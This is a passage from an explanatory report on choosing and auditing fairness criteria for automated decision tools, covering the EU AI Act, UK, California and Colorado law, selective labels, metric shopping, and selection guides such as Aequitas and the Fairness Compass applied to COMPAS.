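- all test reports, dated and signed

The provider of the hiring tool from the earlier sections could meet these demands by reporting predictive parity and explaining that employers care most about how many of their hires succeed, and that the same share of hires succeeds in both groups. Its accuracy figures would also look reassuring. The list doesn't clearly oblige the provider to add that the tool selects far more of the good applicants in Group A than in Group B. It's also unclear whether "performance metrics" includes fairness metrics, so a cautious provider would justify its choice of both.

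Article 27 separately requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, and what the organization will do if the harm occurs. This resembles the first step Amsterdam took before it chose a metric, but the deployer doesn't have to measure anything. A private employer that buys a hiring tool usually doesn't have to do the assessment.

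### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law generally bans processing "special category" data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, point out that this ban can stop an engineer from correcting bias in a dataset.

The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU extended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 4a also lets deployers and providers of other AI systems use sensitive data for this purpose, but doesn't oblige them to. The use must be strictly necessary, a condition that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. The organization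 must also show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough.

Two of the other conditions make independent audits harder. No other party may receive or access the data, and an outside auditor could count as another party. The organization's staff could run the auditor's tests and return the totals, as Amsterdam's staff did for journalists, but the auditor would then have to trust their work. The organization must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor who wanted to apply a different criterion to the same people might have no record of their ethnicity.

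### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to hiring, credit and welfare systems from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so a provider can test for bias well before the high-risk rules require it.

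The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for national equality bodies, explains that providers may choose how to assess their own systems. But if they follow a "harmonised" standard, which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request, the law presumes that they comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that these organizations missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one such standard, on quality management. The unfinished standards include prEN 18283, a draft on managing bias.

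If the bias standard named one criterion, that criterion would become the default across the EU. If it listed several without ranking them, a provider could pick any of them and still get the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, describes several criteria, including demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, without ranking them, and leaves the choice to the reader. Mittelstadt expects the European drafters to consider existing international standards. He also notes that manufacturers play a central role in standards bodies while civil society groups take part mostly as observers, so the companies that the Act regulates may have a lot of influence over how they are tested.

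Equality bodies are the outsiders most likely to notice a badly chosen metric, because they can obtain documents that providers don't publish. Under the 2026 amendments, their requests go through the national market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

### A metric for EU discrimination law

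The AI Act refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so a provider might look to that law for a criterion. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. As under Title VII, a disparity triggers an inquiry that a good justification can end, but EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

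*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how much discretion this leaves to courts. Britain allowed only people with two years in a job to claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough but upheld the rule as justified.

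Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell respond to this uncertainty in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They argue that judges should keep deciding which disparities are unlawful, but that everyone should present the statistics in the same way. They propose conditional demographic disparity, which they think best matches how the Court of Justice prefers to compare groups, by looking at both the people a rule disadvantages and the people it favors. An auditor first calculates:

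Demographic disparity = group's share of rejections − group's share of acceptances

The auditor then repeats the calculation among people who are alike on a legitimate factor. In this invented example the factor is which job they applied for:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 150 of 300 | 50 of 100 | 25% | 25% |
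| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 170 of 400 | 110 of 400 | 55.8% | 39.3% |

The overall disparity is 16.5 points, but it is zero within each job, because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. The measure is closely related to conditional demographic parity and needs no outcome data. In a companion paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), the same three researchers give a legal argument for avoiding outcome data. Equalized odds uses past decisions or results as the standard of correctness, so a tool can pass by reproducing old inequalities. They think such a test is hard to reconcile with EU law, which aims partly to reduce those inequalities.

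That is a good argument where the label is suspect, as with arrests, but the measure, like any conditional test, requires someone to decide which factors are legitimate. Its result also depends heavily on a group's size. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants, and one group's selection rate is half the other's. The disparity is 33 points when the groups are equally large, but only two points when the disadvantaged group is 2% of applicants. A fixed limit in percentage points would therefore give small minorities almost no protection, the same flaw as in Försäkringskassan's procedure.

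Averaging can hide a large disparity. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify testing software includes the measure and averages the results across subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. In the earlier example of a tool that favored Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavored them for finance jobs, the disparities are −33 and +33 points, so the average is zero. An auditor who uses this measure should report every subgroup separately.

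Other scholars doubt that any metric can replace the legal test. Hilde Weerts and colleagues make this case in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), describing the law as "not a decision tree". *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the AI Act, cites their work to show that the relationship between fairness metrics and discrimination law is often unclear. Conditional demographic disparity addresses only the disadvantage. The legal test also covers whether a tool is an appropriate and necessary means to its aim. That depends partly on how well the tool predicts, which cannot be assessed without the outcomes that the metric leaves out.

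### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. Under Section 19, a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Yap and Lim note that claimants can use statistics to show the disadvantage, that there is no set threshold for how large it must be, and that claimants don't have to explain why it occurs.

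The last point matters for opaque tools. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a test required for promotion at about 40% of the rate of their white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't need to explain the disparity. An employer that can't explain its model's disparity is therefore worse off than the claimant, because the employer has to justify using the model.

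The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, expanded the discussion of fairness in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* in March 2023. The ICO discusses several statistical approaches to fairness without prescribing one. It asks organizations to decide on their approach to bias at the start of a project, document it, and record the trade-offs they make. It also warns that complying with data protection law doesn't guarantee compliance with the Equality Act, or the reverse.

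High-risk uses of personal data also require an impact assessment, and the organization must ask the people affected for their views where appropriate. An organization that recorded its criterion and reasons early, and asked those people about them, would have a defensible record by the ICO's standards, but it could still lose an indirect discrimination claim.

### NIST's guidance and California's incentive

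In March 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its main guidance on bias, Special Publication 1270. It divides bias into three kinds: systemic bias in institutions, statistical and computational bias in data and models, and human bias in how people interpret results. NIST argues that developers concentrate too much on the second kind. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but it gives auditors a reason to look beyond the confusion matrix, for example at prejudiced reviews of new hires, a form of human bias.

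California gives employers a stronger incentive to test. Under its civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 1, 2025, both evidence of anti-bias testing and the lack of it are relevant when a worker or applicant claims discrimination. A court may consider how good, effective, recent and broad the testing was, its results, and how the employer responded. The regulations don't require an audit, but employers must keep records of their automated decisions for four years.

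Under this rule, the employer has to justify its choice of criterion to a judge after someone complains. A calibration test would help an employer accused of using a tool that doesn't measure ability to do the job. It would be a weak defense against a claim about selection rates if the employer had never measured them. An employer that tests and then ignores a bad result could weaken its own defense.

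Acting on an audit result also carries legal risk. Replacing a model with one that has a smaller racial gap, for that reason, would strengthen an employer's defense in California but could be intentional discrimination under the Office of Legal Counsel's strict reading of Title VII.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closest to a general American duty to prevent algorithmic bias. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined in terms of unlawful treatment or impact. Deployers would have had to assess each system every year, covering foreseeable risks of discrimination, steps to reduce them, and the metrics used to evaluate performance, but the Act did not specify a fairness criterion. Following NIST's risk management framework could have helped a company defend itself,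 which would have given voluntary federal guidance some legal force.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which removed its requirements for reasonable care, risk management programs and impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new law applies from January 1, 2027. Deployers must tell people when they use automated technology for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or benefits. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the technology's role and offer a chance for human review. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's limitations and risks.

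State discrimination law still applies to these decisions, and complying with the new law's duties is no defense to a discrimination claim. Developers and deployers share liability according to fault. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists several exclusions, including technology used to prevent fraud, so the law might not cover a model like Amsterdam's.

Notice and review can help someone whose file contains an error, but they are poorly suited to finding group disparities. A rejected applicant may receive an accurate explanation of their result and still have no way to learn that the tool rejects most of the capable people in their group. A human reviewer who sees one case at a time also has difficulty detecting that pattern. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) to the loss of what it calls important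 safety and testing requirements.

EPIC also reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 Act, and that the Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit. xAI argued that provisions of the Act violated free speech and equal protection. The repeal may have made some or all of those claims moot, which leaves open how much bias testing a state can constitutionally require.

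### What has to be on file

The rules differ more in the explanations they demand than in the criteria they allow:

| | Reason for the metric | Groups tested | Trade-offs accepted | People consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider's file | Required for performance metrics | Accuracy for the groups the system is meant for | Required for technical solutions | Not required |
| AI Act, deployer's assessment | Not required | Must name affected groups, but not test them | Not required | Encouraged, not required |
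| ICO guidance and UK data protection law | Expected as part of the approach to bias | Left to the organization | Expected | Required where appropriate |
| California employment rules | Not required, but quality of testing counts | Scope of testing counts | Response to results counts | Not required |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Metrics listed, no reason required | Not specified | Steps to reduce risk | Not required |
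| Colorado's 2026 law | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The encouragement to consult comes from Recital 96 of the AI Act, which explains Article 27 but isn't binding. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council and went ahead despite the council's objection. A file under any of these rules could record the same thing, because none of them gives the people consulted a veto.

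### Context and metric shopping

Regulators have a good reason to leave the choice of fairness criterion open, because a rule written for one setting can protect the wrong people in another, as the four-fifths rule would have done with the hospital risk score. An open rule lets an auditor avoid such mistakes without waiting for a legislature to change the rule.

Leaving the choice open also allows metric shopping, in which a company tests a tool in several ways and reports only a test the tool passes. The hiring tool fails demographic parity and equalized odds, but its employer could truthfully publish any of four favorable results: calibration, predictive parity, similar accuracy in the two groups, or conditional demographic parity with the score as the legitimate factor.

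A company can also shop for a passing result by choosing which data to test. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 30% of another in the long run, its impact ratio is 0.75. A test on 200 people from each group will still show a ratio of at least 0.8 about 32% of the time, by chance. A company that tests five separate samples has about an 85% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

The Försäkringskassan case shows how hard it is to prove metric shopping. The agency's 2017 results would have passed the procedure it designed, but it may have sincerely thought the limits were reasonable. An outsider can't tell a bad but honest choice from a convenient one without knowing which other tests the agency considered and when it saw the results.

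The AI Act's requirement to keep all test reports, dated and signed, is useful because providers that obey it will have on file the tests their systems failed as well as the one they prefer. But the file goes to regulators, not the public. In California, a claimant's lawyers could demand an employer's other test results, though the employer might argue that tests its lawyers commissioned are privileged.

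Yap and Lim propose that companies disclose their fairness metrics, the resulting trade-offs and their methods for reducing bias, or explain why they have not. Companies would also release datasets for public inspection or an outside audit. Publishing individual records would conflict with privacy law, and the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data only if they are not shared. For a tool that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups, it would often be enough to publish the eight counts in the two groups' confusion matrices. These counts would not identify anyone if the groups are large, and anyone could use them to calculate the criteria that the company chose not to report.

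## Choosing a criterion: what decided it in each case

Even when a company publishes its counts, someone still has to decide which result counts as a failure. The cases so far differ in who made that decision, and each choice left something out:

| Decision | Benefit or burden | Target label | Criterion tested | Who chose it | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release, COMPAS | Burden | New arrest | Equalized odds | ProPublica | How much of the gap base rates explain |
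| The same COMPAS scores | Burden | New arrest | Predictive parity | Northpointe | Unequal error rates |
| Extra medical care | Benefit | Medical cost | Calibration, on illness as well as cost | Outside researchers | Illnesses that no doctor had recorded |
| Hiring under Title VII | Benefit | Job performance | Selection rates, then validity | Congress and the courts | Unequal error rates |
| Hiring in New York City | Benefit | None needed | Demographic parity | The city | Whether scores predict performance |
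| Personal loans, Upstart | Benefit | Default and early repayment | Demographic parity, with a search for alternatives | Relman Colfax, under an agreement | Whether the alternative predicted well for each group |
| Life insurance, Colorado's draft | Benefit | None needed | Conditional demographic parity | The state regulator | Whether the data predict deaths equally well |
| Welfare checks, Amsterdam | Burden | A judgment that a case deserved investigation | False positive share | The city | Bias against parents |
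| Parental benefit checks, Sweden | Burden | Mistakes in claims | Limits on each group's share | The agency | Unequal false positive rates |

### The facts behind the choices

When the law specifies a measure, the auditor has to report it. New York's rules specify the impact ratio, and courts applying Title VII start from selection rates. Most of the others who chose a criterion had no such instruction.

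When outcome data is missing, as it is for most New York employers, comparing selection rates is the practical choice. Doubts about whether the label measures what it should also matter, but testing them requires a second measure, which the hospital researchers had and neither side in the COMPAS dispute did.

The choice also depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. Amsterdam counted false positives because being investigated is a burden, whereas in hiring or medicine the tool harms the people it misses. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question?* considers a model that predicts which students will graduate. The university has reason to care about predictive value because its graduation rate falls if it admits a student who drops out. A rejected applicant who would have graduated has reason to care about false negatives.

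The choice of criterion also depends on whether people act on a score or on a yes-or-no decision. Calibration matters most to someone who reads the score, such as a judge with a COMPAS report. Upstart's software acts on the prediction directly, so comparing decisions better reflects what applicants experience.

The choosers' interests may have played a part as well. Northpointe and Försäkringskassan both favored tests that their own tools could pass.

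### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Employers, lenders and courts see outcomes only for the people they hire, lend to or release, so an auditor has outcomes only for those people too. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In the hiring example, the employer would know that 70% of the people it hired from each group succeeded, but not how many of the 400 people it rejected from Group A and the 800 from Group B would have succeeded. If none of them would have, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 51% in Group A and 15% in Group B. The employer couldn't calculate the real rates, 84% and 47%, from its records.

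With detention, outcomes are missing for the people the tool selects. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores high and releases everyone else. It sees only the low scorers' outcomes, and 20% of them reoffend in each group, so the tool looks even-handed. The false positive rates of 36% and 9% depend on what the detained people would have done, which nobody observes.

| Whose outcomes the auditor has | What the auditor can test | What the auditor can't test |
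|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Demographic parity, with or without conditions | Every criterion that uses outcomes |
| People selected (hiring, lending, investigations) | Also predictive parity, false positive share, and calibration above the cut-off | Equalized odds |
| People not selected (detention) | Also calibration below the cut-off | Predictive parity and equalized odds |
| Everyone, but with a doubtful label | Every criterion, as measured against that label | Whether results that use the label reflect what people really did |

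Exceptions in hiring records can mislead an auditor. Managers sometimes hire a low scorer who interviews well. If half of those hires succeed but only 20% of all low scorers would, an auditor who treats the hires as typical will overestimate the success rate for low scorers at 50%.

A random sample avoids this. Suppose the employer also hires 100 randomly chosen low scorers from each group, and 20 of each 100 succeed. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor can estimate the true positive rate at 79% to 90% in Group A and 38% to 59% in Group B, enough to establish a gap. But 160 of the 200 extra hires would fail, so few employers will volunteer. Random checks cost welfare agencies much less, and Sweden's agency investigated about 1,000 randomly chosen claims.

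Courts can't reasonably release people at random, but judges differ in how strict they are. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and those people's records supply some of the missing data.

### When group data are incomplete

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants in Group A, 120 of 300 in Group B, and 90 of 300 who left the question about race blank. The published impact ratio is 0.80. If all the applicants who left it blank belong to Group B, the true ratio is 0.70, and if they all belong to Group A, it is 0.97. An auditor should publish that range with the ratio. Missing data is a bigger problem for criteria that use outcomes, because the true positive rate for a group such as Black women may be based on a few dozen records even before any are missing.

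Missing group data can also change which model an audit recommends. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits of four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons.

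Even with complete labels, rerunning the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, altered the recommendation 53.8% of the time. The recommendations were already unstable, so the first figure can't be interpreted without this one. Tomar hid labels only from the methods being compared and evaluated those methods with complete labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong a published gap would be when the auditor lacks labels too.

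### Four selection tools and one case

Several research teams have published guides for choosing a criterion based on facts like these. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) added a "fairness tree" to their audit software, *Aequitas*, after data scientists and policymakers complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on linking them to a real problem. In the version the City of Amsterdam reprints, users choose between equal representation and equal errors. If they choose errors, they state whether they trust the labels, whether the decision punishes or assists people, and whom they most want to protect.

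*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) offers a similar tree, the Fairness Compass. It begins with whether a policy requires equal representation, then covers base rates and the reliability of the recorded outcomes. Only users whose recorded outcomes are reliable go on to choose between predictive value and true positive rates.

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) contains a flowchart built from twelve criteria, including whether the model produces a score or a yes-or-no answer. Users of FairnessLab, the audit software by Hertweck and colleagues, answer six questions about values, and the software builds a measure from their answers instead of leading them to a standard criterion.

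Applied to COMPAS scores in pretrial decisions, the tools disagree:

| Tool | Answers that decide the result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas tree | Arrest records are trustworthy, detention punishes, and people who would not reoffend need protection most | Equal false positive rates |
| Aequitas tree | The same, except that the people detained need protection most | Predictive parity |
| Fairness Compass | No reliable record of reoffending exists | Demographic parity, with or without conditions |
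| 2024 flowchart | The output is a score, and wrongful detention is the main worry | Calibration |
| FairnessLab | How much each outcome helps or harms defendants and the court | A custom comparison of average benefit |

Even the Aequitas tree alone doesn't settle the matter. At its last fork, the user has to choose between ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's.

The Compass and the flowchart give opposite advice about biased data. In the Compass, Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that rely on the recorded outcome when that outcome can't be trusted. In the flowchart, when users suspect bias, Barr and colleagues recommend criteria that compare predictions with recorded outcomes over criteria that compare similar individuals. The Compass has the better advice for COMPAS, because checking predictions against biased arrest records can't reveal the bias in those records.

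Barr and colleagues also advise against criteria based on yes-or-no decisions when base rates differ, and consider equalized odds unsuitable for COMPAS. But switching to scores doesn't remove the conflict, because the Kleinberg theorem applies to scores. Their advice would also leave auditors unable to examine many of the decisions people experience.

FairnessLab's developers used it to audit COMPAS and concluded that reducing bias in COMPAS would mean favoring minority groups more than earlier analyses had suggested. They add that the audit would change if courts used COMPAS to offer places in rehabilitation programs, because being selected would then benefit defendants instead of harming them.

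The tools can mislead even their own developers. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for a US city that planned to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. When help can reach only a small fraction of those in need, the tree leads to true positive rates. The team instead compared false omission rates (the share of people not selected who went on to reoffend), which were 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. With so few people selected, these figures are almost the same as the groups' base rates. No choice of 150 people could have closed the gap, so it is very little evidence about the model.

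Amsterdam's handbook contains a simpler mistake. Its formula for equalized odds divides true positives by everyone selected, which gives the positive predictive value. A developer who followed it would test predictive parity but call it equalized odds.

These tools work better as lists of questions than as sources of answers. Two auditors who disagree can at least find the question they answered differently, and the online version of the Fairness Compass lets users record a reason at each step.

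### An ordered procedure

The following order puts first the steps that can make later ones pointless:

1. Meet the legal minimum. Calculate whatever the law, order or settlement names, in the form it names, even if another criterion fits the case better.
2. Examine the label. Write down what the tool predicts, what the decision-maker wants to know, and how the two could differ between groups. If a second measure of the outcome exists, test against both. If the label is doubtful and no second measure exists, rely more on selection rates.
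3. Choose a primary criterion from the harm. If selection is a burden, compare false positive rates. If it is a benefit, compare true positive rates. If people read the score, test calibration too. If the data can't support the right criterion, use the closest one they can support and say so.
4. Report the other criteria, with their uncertainty.
5. Search for a model that does better on the primary criterion at similar accuracy.
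6. Record the reasons for each choice, and set a date for the next audit.

The auditor should write down the choices in steps 2 and 3 before seeing any results, because that makes metric shopping much harder.

Uncertainty in step 4 can change the conclusion. In the hiring example, the true positive rates differ by 37 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be about 21 points, and gaps smaller than that would be undetectable. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) offers statistical tests for performance differences between subgroups, designed to work even with relatively small datasets.

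In step 5, the auditor should compare each group's results before and after a repair, because a gap can close without anyone gaining. In the audits that Tomar simulated, group-specific thresholds for equalized odds produced this "levelling down", lowering both population-wide and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Few of those models would have passed an audit with a strict limit on lost accuracy, but a report that showed only the smaller gap would have made them look successful.

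A date for the next audit matters because retraining or a change in applicants can reopen a gap while overall accuracy holds steady. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up, from check to check, any amount by which the gap in selection rates exceeds 11 percentage points, and raises an alert once the total passes 10 points. With monthly checks, a gap that stays at 13 points would add two points a month and trigger the alert in the sixth month. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, so its rate of false alarms in real use is unknown.

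### The same counts in three settings

Suppose three different tools each produced the same eight counts as the two-group example. A high score leads to a job with the first tool, detention before trial with the second, and a place in a program of extra medical care with the third.

| | Hiring | Pretrial detention | Extra medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label | Satisfactory review | New arrest | Serious illness |
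| Outcomes known for | People hired | People released | Everyone |
| Quantity the law names | Selection rates | Often none | None |
| Primary criterion | Demographic parity | Equal false positive rates | Equal true positive rates |
| Result, A and B | 60% and 20% | 36% and 9% | 84% and 47% |
| Group with the complaint | B | A | B |

In hiring, the people harmed are capable applicants whom the employer rejects, which is a reason to compare true positive rates. But the employer has no outcomes for rejected applicants, and the reviews may be biased. The auditor therefore uses selection rates instead, which the law requires anyway, and reports an impact ratio of 0.33. The auditor also reports the equal success rates among people hired, as evidence in the employer's favor. If the employer later hires a random sample of low scorers, the auditor can also estimate true positive rates.

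In detention, the harm falls on people who would not have reoffended, and Group A bears more of it. The auditor also has to ask how much of this gap a biased arrest record could have produced. Suppose 100 of Group B's low scorers reoffended without being caught. The group's false positive rate would rise only from 9% to 10%, so the finding would hold, although the group's true positive rate would fall from 47% to 35%.

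Because judges read the score, the auditor also reports that it is calibrated on arrests. The court has no outcomes for the people it detains, which is the harder problem. The auditor could apply the tool to defendants whom judges released before the court adopted it, but that sample still leaves out everyone judges detained.

In medical care, the harm falls on sick patients whom the tool misses, 160 of 300 in Group B and 80 of 500 in Group A. The hospital has health records for everyone, so the auditor can measure these misses directly if the label is illness rather than cost. The hospital could also respond by enlarging the program, since a place does very little harm to a patient who doesn't need it, but a court can't offer a similar remedy by detaining more people.

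### Who should choose

An audit that reports several criteria can be harder to follow than one that reports a single criterion. Choosing a primary criterion helps, especially if the auditor states the result in counts of people. For example, the tool flagged 36 of every 100 people in Group A who would not have reoffended, and 9 of every 100 such people in Group B. The other results can go in a table below.

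Publishing only one criterion would be simpler still but easy to game. For example, a lottery satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and only reporting how often the selected people succeed would show that it is useless.

A more serious objection is that auditors have no authority to decide whose mistakes matter most. Their expertise is in measurement, and choosing between protecting honest claimants and catching more errors is a political decision. The most defensible division is for legislatures or regulators to set the minimum, and for a named official in the organization that uses the tool to choose the primary criterion and sign the reasons. The auditor would then check whether the data support that criterion and disclose publicly any harm the choice hides. The organization could still choose badly, but the person responsible would be identifiable.

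People affected by the tool should be involved before that official decides. The City of Amsterdam advises developers to meet with data scientists, decision-makers and a representative sample of those affected, and to show them simulated results under different scenarios. The participants may still disagree. The manager of a medical program has to pay for every wasted place, so will worry about false positives, while patients will worry about being missed.

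There is little evidence on which criterion affected people prefer. Amsterdam's handbook, citing a 2019 study by Srivastava and colleagues, states that demographic parity most closely matches people's idea of fairness. But a general preference is a weak guide to a particular tool, since equal selection rates would have hurt Black patients in the hospital case. Some affected people may also reject every criterion, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did by opposing the model itself.

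Another proposal is to take the weights from the legal system. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* describes a method that minimizes the damages a court might award to people a tool misclassified. Lawyers estimate how likely a court is to prefer each fairness criterion and what each wrong decision would cost. If they estimate a 70% chance that a court would judge by selection rates, and a rejected applicant would win $50,000 on that basis, rejecting that applicant adds $35,000 to the expected cost. The method then searches for the pair of thresholds, one for each group, with the lowest total expected cost.

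On the COMPAS data, this produced cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.41, slightly favoring Black defendants:

| | One cut-off of 0.50 | Cut-offs from damages |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of demographic parity | 0.236 | 0.029 |
| Violation of equalized odds | 0.162 | 0.033 |
| Violation of equal predictive values | 0.062 | 0.154 |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.7% |

Unlike most audits, the method makes the trade-off explicit and puts a price on it. But courts rarely use formal fairness criteria, so the weights would be lawyers' guesses. Discrimination law may also forbid the method's output, a different cut-off for each race. Damages also depend on which claims the law currently allows. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, the expected damages for unequal selection rates without evidence of intent would fall sharply, even though the rejected applicants would be no better off.
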